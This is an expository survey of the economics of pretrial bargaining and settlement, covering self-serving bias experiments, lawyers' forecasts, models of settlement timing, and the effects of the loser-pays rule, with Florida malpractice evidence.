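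In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) looked for this bias in a simulated lawsuit. The case came from a real dispute in Texas in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000, and they reused it in later experiments. They randomly assigned students to play the motorcyclist or the driver. In the later experiments, both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports, and each knew that the other had read them. A judge who had seen the same material had awarded $30,560, but the students didn't know the figure.

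Before bargaining, each student privately guessed the judge's award and named a fair settlement. Guesses within $5,000 of the award earned a bonus. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, making sealed offers every five minutes. Each failed round except the last cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never settled, the judge's award applied.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' guesses across these experiments were, on average, almost twice as high as defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also less likely to settle. Private information can't explain these results because neither side had any.

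A stubborn student might both guess high and refuse to compromise, so the link between guesses and settlement doesn't prove that bias prevents agreement. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same team, therefore varied when the students learned their roles. Some knew their role before reading the file, while others read it and made their guesses first, so they had no side to favor. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, recounts that students who knew their roles from the start showed more bias, took longer to settle and failed to settle more often. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter once the researchers controlled for differences in the two sides' perceptions.

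The effect may be smaller than this experiment suggested. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the effect was so much smaller that a Bayesian analysis favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful, partly because the students' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements.

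### What narrowed the gap

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff also tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students. Before bargaining, half the students read that litigants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then listed the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
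| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In earlier experiments, simply telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune.

The improvement is large, but the experiment was small. Nine pairs failed to settle without the list, and one failed with it. The instructions also told students that awards are often worse than people expect, so some may have adjusted their guesses to suit the researchers.

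Differing guesses don't fully explain why pairs failed to settle. The gap between a pair's guesses averaged $41,800 among pairs that failed and $6,562 among those that settled. But reaching the judge cost a pair $50,000 in fees, so under the coin-toss model's rule, even a $41,800 gap left room for a deal in the first round. By the last round, the pair had already paid those fees, so a much smaller gap could block agreement. Something else must have kept many of these pairs from settling earlier. The 1993 study suggests one reason: students seemed to care more about getting what they considered fair than about maximizing their expected winnings.

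### Lawyers' forecasts and refused offers

Experienced lawyers were nearly as overconfident as less experienced ones in a 2010 survey that Vasserman and Yildiz describe. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked American lawyers with a case set for trial how likely they were to achieve their minimum goal. Lawyers with at least ten years' experience put the chance at 63% on average, and 55% succeeded. The others predicted 64%, and 54% succeeded. Individual estimates ranged from about 20% to 90%, but at most levels of confidence about half the lawyers succeeded.

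If both lawyers in the fire case overrated their chances by 10 points, their estimates would be 20 points apart. A trial requires a gap of 30 points, so overconfidence of this size would cause one only if the two sides also disagreed for other reasons.

The survey may also overstate how biased lawyers are in general, because it covered only cases set for trial. Even if lawyers were too pessimistic as often as they were too optimistic, the pessimists would settle more easily, and the remaining cases would be those in which lawyers had been too optimistic.

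Plaintiff Magazine's *Making the right decision at mediation* reports on a study that compared the offers litigants refused with what they got at trial. It covered more than 9,000 settlement decisions by California litigants over 41 years. In 61% of cases, plaintiffs did no better at trial than the offer they had refused. Defendants made the mistake of refusing an offer that was no worse for them than the trial result in only 24% of cases, but their mistakes cost much more.

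These figures don't show that plaintiffs are more overconfident, because a sensible gamble can lose most of the time. Suppose both sides in the fire case know that the plaintiff has a 30% chance of winning, so a trial is worth $15,000 to the plaintiff and costs the defendant $45,000 on average. The plaintiff refuses an offer of $10,000, and the defendant refuses a demand for $50,000. Both refusals are reasonable, yet the plaintiff will regret refusing 70% of the time and the defendant 30%. To detect overconfidence, researchers would need to compare the average amounts won and lost as well as the number of mistakes.

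*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards that also found self-serving judgments of fairness. The researchers asked each side which other districts it considered comparable, and linked differences between the two sides' answers to failed negotiations. Autor points out that the answers may have been strategic, since negotiators have reason to name districts that support their demands.

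### Why a confident opponent should be a warning

One theoretical objection to explaining trials by optimism is that a rational litigant who meets a confident opponent should wonder what the opponent knows and become less confident.

Suppose both sides in the fire case start out giving the plaintiff a 50% chance of winning, and each privately consults a different expert, whose opinion is right 70% of the time. The plaintiff's expert blames the wiring, so the plaintiff raises its estimate to 70%. The defendant's expert doesn't, so the defendant lowers its estimate to 30%. A gap of 40 points would lead to a trial. But if each side learned the other's estimate, it could work out what the other expert had concluded. The two opinions would cancel out, so both estimates would return to 50% and the case would settle.

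Robert Aumann proved a general version of this in 1976. Two rational people who start with the same beliefs can't keep disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

One reply is that people really are biased. In the accident experiments, both sides had the same file, so neither could treat the other's confidence as a sign of hidden evidence. Litigants who believe that only their opponents are biased will also dismiss an opponent's confidence instead of learning from it. The lawyers' forecasts support this reply. If the lawyers had rationally taken into account that the other side had not settled, about 80% of those who reported an 80% chance would have succeeded.

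The other reply is that each side has different evidence and doesn't reveal all of it. In an example from Klerman and colleagues, a driver was going at about the speed limit of 30 miles an hour, but the plaintiff's evidence might suggest 35 and the defendant's 25. In their model, each side learns from the other's offer, but close cases still tend to go to trial because each side also bargains for a better price. Lee and Klerman found very similar results when the parties simply held different beliefs, so it is hard to tell which reply is right from the kinds of cases that reach trial.

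However, the remedies differ. Exchanging evidence should help if each side knows something the other doesn't. It would not have helped the students in the accident experiments, who already had the same evidence. They did better after listing the weaknesses in their own case.

Bias and private information can also reinforce each other. Landeo describes a 2002 model by Farmer and Pecorino that adds bias to Bebchuk's model of one final offer. Suppose again that the plaintiff's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80%, and that the electrician knows more about it than the plaintiff does, but now underrates it by ten points. If the plaintiff knows about this bias, the best demand is still $65,000. Electricians now refuse it when the true chance is below 60%, rather than below 50%, so the share of cases that go to trial rises from half to two-thirds.

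### When cases settle

Overconfidence may explain late settlements better than it explains trials. Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992) reports a laboratory study of bargaining in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. The size of the two sides' bias strongly predicted how long the strike lasted.

In real lawsuits, the number of settlements tends to fall as cases get older, then many of the remaining cases settle just before trial. Vasserman and Yildiz call this pattern U-shaped. Researchers can see the late rise, known as the deadline effect, only if they know the trial date. In a study of Arizona cases with known trial dates, 70% settled within 30 days of that date.

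Studies disagree on how the settlement rate, the share of still-open cases that settle in a given period, changes as cases age. The rate can rise even while the number of settlements falls. If 30 of 100 cases settle in the first month and 25 of the remaining 70 in the second, the rate rises from 30% to 36%. Fournier and Zuehlke estimated that the rate grows roughly with the square of a case's age, so a two-year-old case is almost four times as likely to settle in a given month as a one-year-old case, but Daniel Kessler found a slight decline.

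### Waiting for evidence that will convince the other side

Optimism alone doesn't explain late settlements. If two sides disagree too much to settle today and nothing will change their minds, they will go to trial. If they disagree less, they may as well settle now. Vasserman and Yildiz add the possibility that decisive evidence, such as a surveillance tape, will appear before trial. Each side expects this evidence to prove it right, so both are willing to wait.

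Suppose a case like the fire claim has a trial date a year away. Waiting costs each side $1,000 a month, and a trial would cost each side another $15,000. Each month there is a 10% chance that evidence will reveal how the court would rule. The two sides settle for $100,000 if the evidence shows that the electrician is liable, and the plaintiff drops the case if it shows that he is not liable.

The plaintiff estimates its chance of winning at 62%, while the defendant estimates the plaintiff's chance at 38%.

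- The plaintiff expects to gain $6,200 from new evidence (10% × 62% × $100,000).
- The defendant expects to lose only $3,800 to it (10% × 38% × $100,000).
- The difference of $2,400 is more than the $2,000 that the month costs them both, so they wait.

On the eve of trial, the same two people settle because a trial would cost them $30,000, while their estimates of the average judgment differ by only $24,000. Earlier, they could wait a month to find out who was right, which cost much less than a trial.

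In general, let *y* be the gap between the two estimates, *λ* the monthly chance of evidence, *c* the two sides' combined monthly cost and *S* the settlement if the evidence shows liability. The two sides wait if

*yλS* > *c*.

In this example, the parties wait if the gap is more than 20 points, and they go to trial if it is more than 30 and no evidence has appeared. If waiting cost half as much, a gap of just over 10 points would delay settlement. Overconfidence too moderate to cause a trial can therefore still cause a long delay.

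The U-shape appears when some pairs disagree more than others. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything from zero to 40 points.

| How the dispute ends | Share of disputes |
|---|---|
| The two sides settle at once | 50% |
| Evidence appears during the year | 36% |
| They settle on the eve of trial without new evidence | 7% |
| They go to trial | 7% |

Evidence ends 5% of all disputes in the first month but less than 2% in the twelfth, because fewer disputes remain by then. Another 7% then settle on the eve of trial.

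Bargaining power can change when the two sides settle. In the example, they have equal costs and equal bargaining power. Suppose instead that waiting costs the plaintiff $500 a month and the defendant $1,500. If evidence of liability appears early, the defendant will pay extra to avoid the remaining months of costs. This makes early evidence worth more to the plaintiff and waiting for it more attractive. Two sides with a gap of 19 points would now wait until about 11 months before trial and then settle, whether the trial was originally two years away or four. If the defendant has the stronger position, the two sides settle either at the start or on the eve of trial, unless evidence appears in between.

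Vasserman and Yildiz conclude that courts should schedule discovery early. If the two sides expect a lot of evidence soon, they have more reason to wait for it, so a late discovery period can delay settlement.

### What the other explanations predict

Some of the other models predict a different pattern.

| Explanation | Soon after filing | Just before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists wait for evidence | Many settle | Many settle |
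| One side has private information and each round of offers is costly | Many settle | Many settle |
| War of Attrition with a trial date | Some give up | Nobody gives up |
| Defendant stalls until the plaintiff sues | Nearly all settle | Almost none are left |
| Game of Chicken with free meetings | None settle | All settlements happen here |

The deadline effect counts against the War of Attrition as a general explanation, because players in that game stop conceding as the trial approaches, which is when real litigants settle most. Stalling explains why plaintiffs file suits, but not why the parties then wait until just before trial to settle. The Game of Chicken explains a last-minute rush to settle but not the early settlements.

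The fall in the number of settlements as cases get older is much weaker evidence. Even if open cases always settled at the same rate, fewer would settle each month because fewer would still be open.

Optimism and private information are hard to tell apart by the timing of settlements alone. Vasserman and Yildiz acknowledge that their predictions resemble those of Spier's model of repeated offers. The two explanations differ most clearly in what the parties believe. If both sides reason correctly from private information, their forecasts should be right on average, but the lawyers' forecasts were not.

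### Two studies of malpractice claims

Malpractice insurers in Florida must report every claim they close, including those that end without payment, so researchers can see when plaintiffs drop their claims as well as when they settle.

*Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem* (Watanabe, 2007) uses claims from 1985 to 1999 to estimate a model in which the two sides start with different beliefs and learn from evidence. Each piece of evidence favors one side but doesn't decide the case. Suppose the plaintiff's side puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 70%, the defendant puts it at 30%, and each treats its starting belief as equivalent to ten pieces of evidence. If ten real pieces arrive and split evenly, the estimates move to 60% and 40%. If all ten favor the plaintiff, they move to 85% and 65%. The gap halves in both cases, so evidence brings the estimates closer whichever side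 it favors.

Watanabe's main finding, however, is an estimate that plaintiffs' lawyers in these cases acted largely in their own interests. They paid the legal costs and received a share of any recovery, so they had reason to settle or drop a case sooner than their clients would want. On a scale from zero, for a lawyer who serves only the client's interests, to one, for a lawyer who serves only their own, the estimate was 0.81. The timing of a settlement may therefore depend on who pays the legal costs as well as on what each side believes. Because the model assumes that the two sides start with different beliefs, its estimates can't show that optimism, rather than private information, causes the delay.

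Honryo, Takahashi and Takahashi (2021), in *Justice Delayed is Justice Denied*, studied what happens when courts become slower. Lenders in Florida must sue to foreclose on a home, and during the housing crisis new real estate suits in the state's circuit courts rose from 4,300 in April 2007 to 39,000 in March 2010. Lenders in California and Michigan can foreclose without going to court, so courts there had no similar surge. The study compared malpractice claims against doctors in the three states for deaths and serious permanent injuries between 2001 and 2012. Settlement came an average of 3.76 years after the injury.

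After the crisis began, Florida claims that ended in payment settled faster than before, relative to those in the other two states. Claims that ended without payment took longer. The estimated changes in the settlement rate were only a few percent.

Honryo and colleagues explain this with a War of Attrition in which only the doctor knows whether the injury was the doctor's fault. At any time, the doctor can pay a fixed amount or the plaintiff can give up. Each side is willing to continue because the other might give in, as in other mixed equilibria.

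Suppose the payment is $100,000, the plaintiff thinks there is an even chance that the doctor is at fault, and continuing costs the plaintiff $5,000 a month. For that cost to be worthwhile, a doctor at fault must have a 10% chance of paying each month, either voluntarily or after a trial. If the chance of a trial that month is 2%, the doctor must pay voluntarily about 8.2% of the time. If slower courts cut the chance of a trial to 1%, that figure rises to 9.1%. Slower courts also give a doctor at fault more reason to hold out, so plaintiffs must become less likely to give up. Doctors who did nothing wrong are worse off because the claims against them last longer.

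The finding on paid claims is more reliable than the finding on unpaid ones, because the California and Michigan records include only claims that ended in payment and so offer no direct comparison for Florida's unpaid claims.

Faster payment doesn't rule out optimism either. In Vasserman and Yildiz's model, a more distant trial makes immediate settlement more likely if the defendant has the stronger bargaining position, but can delay settlement if the plaintiff does. The unpaid claims would be a better test, because plaintiffs in that model give up when evidence shows that they would lose, and a crowded court has no obvious effect on how soon that evidence appears. If plaintiffs do hold on longer when courts slow down, they are probably responding to how they expect the defendant to behave, as in Honryo and colleagues' model.

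## What happens when the loser pays both sides' costs

Several of the models fit win rates and the timing of settlements about equally well. A change in the rules offers another test, because the models predict different effects. Under the loser-pays rule, or English rule, the losing side in the fire case would pay the whole $30,000 in trial costs. Most Western countries use some version of this rule. Katz (1998) notes in *Indemnity of Legal Fees* that winners seldom recover all their costs, partly because courts reimburse only what they consider reasonable.

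If both sides agree that the plaintiff has an even chance of winning, the rule doesn't change the settlement range, because each side still expects to pay $15,000 in costs on average. When the odds are uneven, the range stays $30,000 wide but moves in favor of the stronger side.

| Plaintiff's chance of winning | Range if each side pays its own costs | Range if the loser pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5,000 to $35,000 | −$4,000 to $26,000 |
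| 50% | $35,000 to $65,000 | $35,000 to $65,000 |
| 80% | $65,000 to $95,000 | $74,000 to $104,000 |

The rule can affect which suits plaintiffs bring and which of those go to trial, and the two effects can work in opposite directions.

### Which suits are worth bringing

American politicians who favor loser-pays argue that it discourages weak suits and encourages strong ones. Shavell worked out when this is true. Let *p* be the plaintiff's chance of winning, *J* the judgment and *c* each side's trial cost. A trial is worthwhile for the plaintiff

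- under the American rule, if *p* is greater than *c*/*J*;
- under loser-pays, if *p* is greater than 2*c*/(*J* + 2*c*).

| Size of claim | Chance needed, American rule | Chance needed, loser-pays |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Never worthwhile | 75% |
| $20,000 | 75% | 60% |
| $30,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $100,000 | 15% | 23% |

Loser-pays therefore helps plaintiffs with small, strong claims and deters those with large, weak ones. A plaintiff with a 90% chance of winning $10,000 would lose $6,000 on average at trial under the American rule, but gain $6,000 under loser-pays. A plaintiff with a 10% chance of winning $100,000 would lose $5,000 on average under the American rule and $17,000 under loser-pays. One drawback, Katz points out, is that the suits loser-pays encourages are expensive to try compared with what they are worth.

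The rule may not deter a plaintiff who can drop the suit before trial without paying the other side's costs. Suppose the two sides will learn, before spending anything on the trial, whether the plaintiff's chance of winning is 90% or 10%, and both are equally likely. The plaintiff drops the case if the chance is 10%. If it is 90%, a trial is worth $75,000 to the plaintiff under the American rule and $87,000 under loser-pays. The suit is therefore worth $43,500 at the start under loser-pays, compared with $37,500 under the American rule.

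Courts can target weak suits more precisely by shifting costs only when one side wins by a wide margin. A plaintiff who loses badly is more likely to have known that the claim was weak than one who loses narrowly. Bebchuk and Chang (1994), in *An Analysis of Fee-Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, study such rules for plaintiffs who can't be sure how a case will end.

### Why optimists go to trial more often

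In the coin-toss model, the loser-pays rule makes trials more likely because each side expects the other to pay. *p*<sub>P</sub> and *p*<sub>D</sub> are again the plaintiff's and defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and *C* is their total cost.

- The least the plaintiff will accept is *p*<sub>P</sub>*J* − (1 − *p*<sub>P</sub>)*C*.
- The most the defendant will pay is *p*<sub>D</sub>(*J* + *C*).

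The case therefore goes to trial when

*p*<sub>P</sub> − *p*<sub>D</sub> > *C*/(*J* + *C*).

Under the American rule, the right-hand side was *C*/*J*. In the fire case, loser-pays lowers it from 0.30 to $30,000 divided by $130,000, or 0.23. Suppose the plaintiff puts the chance that the plaintiff wins at 65% and the defendant puts it at 40%. Under the American rule, the plaintiff would accept as little as $50,000 and the defendant would pay up to $55,000, so they could settle. Under loser-pays, the plaintiff wants at least $54,500 and the defendant will pay no more than $52,000, so they can't.

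If each side is certain of winning, neither expects to pay anything for the trial, so no settlement is possible however expensive the trial is.

The effect of loser-pays on settlement depends on what the two sides disagree about. If they agree on the odds of winning but expect judgments of different sizes, they agree on who will probably pay the costs, so the rule doesn't affect whether they settle. If both are pessimistic about their odds but disagree about the size of the judgment, the rule makes settlement easier.

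### Why the spending contest loses its brake

The coin-toss calculation holds legal costs fixed, but the loser-pays rule also changes how much each side wants to spend. In the basic spending contest, the plaintiff spends *x*, the defendant spends *y*, and the plaintiff wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). Under loser-pays, the plaintiff has a *y*/(*x* + *y*) chance of paying the whole bill of *x* + *y*, so the plaintiff's expected cost is *y*. Likewise, the defendant's expected cost is *x*.

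- The plaintiff expects to end up with *Jx*/(*x* + *y*) − *y*.
- The defendant expects to lose *Jx*/(*x* + *y*) + *x*.

A side's own spending no longer affects its expected costs, because an extra dollar makes the bill larger but also makes the other side more likely to pay it, and the two effects cancel. Each side therefore gains by spending more, whatever the other does, until it runs out of money or reaches a limit set by the court.

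When the loser pays both sides' costs, the contest becomes a true Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side's dominant strategy is to spend as much as possible. If each side in the fire case can afford $40,000, both spend it all and the plaintiff expects to keep $10,000. If both had spent $15,000, the plaintiff would have expected to keep $35,000.

A limit on reimbursement restores most of the restraint on spending. If the winner can recover no more than $15,000, each side spends $32,500, compared with $25,000 under the American rule. The merits also restrain spending. Katz describes a 1987 model by Charles Plott in which loser-pays has no effect on spending if the parties' efforts can't change the result, and raises it without limit if effort alone determines the result. Between these extremes, the increase can still be large. If the decisiveness of effort is 0.6, each side in an even case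 spends $15,000 under the American rule and $75,000 under loser-pays.

### Whether higher costs bring settlements back

Higher costs give the two sides more reason to settle, which could reverse the coin-toss prediction. If loser-pays raised joint spending in the fire case from $30,000 to more than about $42,900, the two sides would go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differed by more than 30 percentage points, so there would be fewer trials than under the American rule.

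Katz's simulation, published in 1987, suggested that the rule would raise spending per case by about 125%. Joint costs in the fire case would then be $67,500, and only a gap of more than 40 points would lead to a trial. John Hause's 1989 simulation also found that higher costs would outweigh optimism and lead to more settlements. John Donohue reran Hause's simulation with figures he considered more realistic and found more trials. Predicting whether the rule leads to more or fewer trials therefore requires a good estimate of how much it raises spending.

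Risk aversion also favors settlement, because loser-pays raises the difference between winning and losing the fire case from $100,000 to $130,000. The risk-averse plaintiff with $37,500 in savings would settle for $25,000 under the American rule but for only about $14,800 under loser-pays.

A 1988 experiment by Don Coursey and Linda Stanley tested bargaining under this kind of risk. Pairs of students negotiated how to divide tokens worth money. If they couldn't agree, a random draw decided the division and cost the pair 40% of the tokens' value. Pairs settled more often when the student with the smaller share had to pay the whole cost than when the two split it. But every student knew the odds of the draw, so the experiment left out the optimism and private information that could lead to more trials under loser-pays.

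### When only one side knows the odds

Bebchuk's screening model, like the coin-toss model, predicts more trials under loser-pays. The trial's outcome now decides who pays the legal costs as well as who wins the judgment, so more money depends on the odds that only the electrician knows.

If the plaintiff's chance of winning is again between 20% and 80%, the gap between the lowest and highest average amounts at stake grows from $60,000 to $78,000, while a settlement still saves $30,000. The plaintiff's best demand rises from $65,000 to $74,000, and the share of cases that go to trial rises from 50% to about 62%.

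The extra trials involve electricians with weaker defenses, so the plaintiffs' win rate at trial rises from 35% to about 38%. Plaintiffs can therefore win more often under loser-pays even if they bring the same suits.

If the private information concerns the damages instead, the rule does not change the trial rate, because both sides agree on the plaintiff's odds of winning and therefore on how much of the costs each can expect to pay. Reinganum and Wilde showed this for their signaling model in 1986.

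A related rule shifts costs to a party that refuses an offer and then does worse at trial. In a 1994 model by Kathryn Spier, the rule leads to more settlements than the American rule when the plaintiff has private information about damages, but fewer when the private information is about liability.

### What the rule does to Chicken and attrition

Katz's survey doesn't apply the rule to either of these games, so the predictions for the fire case below are inferences from their payoffs.

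In the Game of Chicken, loser-pays changes nothing if the odds are even and costs stay the same, because a trial still leaves each side with $35,000. If costs rise, a trial becomes worse for both, and in the mixed equilibrium each side holds out less often. With uneven odds, the rule can determine which side yields. Suppose the plaintiff has a 54% chance of winning, still demands $60,000, and is still offered $40,000. Under the American rule, a trial is worth $39,000 to the plaintiff, who would therefore accept $40,000 from a defendant who held firm. Under loser-pays, a trial is worth $40,200, so the plaintiff would hold out and the defendant would do best to pay $60,000. The model therefore gives some reason to expect fewer trials under loser-pays, and none to expect more.

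In the War of Attrition, the result depends on whether a side that gives up has to pay the other's bills. If it does, each month of waiting adds $10,000 to the cost of quitting but also makes winning more valuable. In the mixed equilibrium, each side's quitting rate starts at 10% a month and falls to 5% after ten months. The average contest still lasts ten months and costs the two sides a combined $100,000. More contests end early, but 4% last longer than 40 months, compared with about 2% under the American rule.

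The loser-pays rule can favor a side that could not pay if it lost. *Innovation and Patent Litigation with Financial Constraints* (2021) models a patent suit in which both firms pay continuing legal costs and either can quit before the court rules. A challenger that loses has to leave the market and has no money to reimburse the patent holder, but a patent holder that loses has to pay and may go out of business. The rule therefore makes litigation more expensive for the patent holder, which settles for a lower royalty.

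### A model with both bargaining and spending

*Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules* (Gong and McAfee, 2000) combines bargaining and spending, while most of these models cover only one. The parties first try to settle, and if they fail, each chooses how much evidence to collect for trial. A share *P* of the available evidence favors the plaintiff. Each side presents only what helps it, and its chance of winning is its share of all the evidence presented. Gong and McAfee call a settlement fair if it equals *P* times the claim.

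Let *φ* be the share of the winner's costs that the loser has to reimburse. In an even case, each side spends

*J*/(4(1 − *φ*)).

In the fire case, that is $25,000 under the American rule, $50,000 if the loser reimburses half, and $125,000 if the loser reimburses 80%.

If both sides know *P*, they always settle. Under the American rule, they settle for the fair amount. As *φ* rises, the settlement shifts in favor of the side with the stronger case, because evidence costs that side less to find and loser-pays makes this advantage more valuable.

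Trials can occur when neither side knows *P* and each has privately seen one piece of evidence. One side makes a final offer, and the case goes to trial only if each side's evidence favors itself, which happens a sixth of the time. For a $100,000 claim, the two sides together spend $40,000 on a trial under the American rule. They would spend about $43,100 if the loser reimbursed 10% of the winner's costs. The average settlement would fall from $25,000 to $24,250 when both pieces of evidence favor the defendant, and rise from $75,000 to $75,750 when both favor the plaintiff.

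Plaintiffs with unfavorable evidence expect a lower payoff under a loser-pays rule, so fewer of them should sue. But each trial costs more, so total legal spending could rise or fall.

The model can't show whether loser-pays makes trials more common. Each side's evidence either helps that side or doesn't, so a small change in the rule never moves a case from settlement to trial. Gong and McAfee acknowledge this and suggest that researchers could answer the question using a model with more detailed private information.

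### Florida's experiment with malpractice suits

The best-known evidence comes from Florida, which applied loser-pays to medical malpractice claims for injuries that occurred between July 1980 and September 1985. Doctors had lobbied for the law but turned against it after a court ordered a doctor to pay a plaintiff's multimillion-dollar attorney fees.

Edward Snyder and James Hughes compared claims under the two rules in a 1990 study. Hughes and Snyder added results on verdicts and payments in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (1995). Helland and Yoon reanalyzed the state's records in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (2014), using 6,003 claims that plaintiffs had filed in court.

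| | Snyder and Hughes, loser-pays | Snyder and Hughes, American rule | Helland and Yoon, loser-pays | Helland and Yoon, American rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims dropped | 54% | 44% | 33% | 36% |
| Remaining claims settled | 88% | 81% | 74% | 79% |
| Remaining claims decided in court | 12% | 19% | 26% | 21% |
| Trials won by plaintiffs | 22% | 11% | 25% | 17% |

In Snyder and Hughes's figures, about 6% of all claims reached trial under loser-pays, compared with 11% under the American rule. But when they compared similar claims, those that plaintiffs didn't drop were more likely to go to trial under loser-pays. The overall share fell because plaintiffs dropped many of the claims that would otherwise have been tried. On this account, the rule deterred weak claims and made the remaining disputes harder to settle, as the coin-toss and screening models predict.

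Helland and Yoon's figures also show fewer settlements among the remaining claims, but not more dropped claims. The two sets of figures count different things, since Snyder and Hughes included claims that never became lawsuits, and Helland and Yoon counted summary judgments as court decisions. With a sample closer to Snyder and Hughes's, Helland and Yoon still found fewer dropped claims under loser-pays. They suggest that settlement under the American rule may have looked rarer than it was because Snyder and Hughes used claims from the mid-1970s, when trials were more common anyway.

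### Whether the claims improved

In both analyses, plaintiffs won more often under loser-pays and received more when they won. In Hughes and Snyder's data, the average award to a winning plaintiff was $321,346 under loser-pays and $215,828 under the American rule. Hughes and Snyder conclude that the claims that reached the point where the parties decide whether to settle must have been better under loser-pays.

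The rule may also have changed which claims went to trial, so Helland and Yoon estimated how much that could affect their results. They assumed that any case that settled under loser-pays would also have settled under the American rule. About a fifth of the loser-pays trials would then not have taken place under the American rule. They removed either the largest or the smallest fifth of awards to get a range for the effect on cases that would have gone to trial under both rules. The median award rose by between $110,000 and $460,000 in 2011 dollars. The change in the average award could have been anywhere from a fall of $150,000 to a rise of $596,000.

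Average settlements also rose, but that result became inconclusive once Helland and Yoon accounted for the rule's possible effect on which claims plaintiffs dropped. They also assume that loser-pays never turns a trial into a settlement. If higher costs or fear of risk made some people settle, the ranges could be wrong.

Larger awards don't necessarily mean stronger claims, because higher legal costs may have driven away patients with small injuries. Some plaintiffs seem to have welcomed the rule, since many people injured in 1984 sued in August and September 1985, just before it ended.

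The evidence on spending is weaker. Snyder and Hughes estimated that loser-pays raised the defense's costs by $13,214 in a tried case and $7,632 in a settled one, in 1980 dollars. Helland and Yoon found no clear increase in either kind of case. Neither result supports the simplest contest model's prediction of unlimited spending. But Florida's law wasn't a pure test of that prediction, because defendants could limit what they owed by making a formal settlement offer, and insolvent losers didn't have to pay.

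### Evidence from outside Florida

Simple comparisons between countries can't isolate the effect of loser-pays, because the United States also differs from other countries in its courts, lawyers' fees and social insurance. Comparisons within the United States are more useful but still limited. Fournier and Zuehlke found that federal lawsuits under loser-pays were less likely to settle. Katz warns that these cases were few and came from a handful of specialized fields, so the type of dispute could explain the difference.

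Some American laws shift costs only when the plaintiff wins. If the electrician had to pay the shop owner's $15,000 after losing but could recover nothing after winning, a gap of 26 points would be enough to lead to a trial. That threshold is between those for the other two rules. Stewart Schwab and Theodore Eisenberg studied such a law from 1976, which covered suits over violations of constitutional rights. Trials in these suits became more common compared with other federal civil cases, and plaintiffs won a smaller share of them, but there was little sign that more suits were filed. This fits the prediction that plaintiffs bargain harder when they expect someone else to pay their lawyers. But the changes were small, and some courts had already been shifting costs before the law passed.
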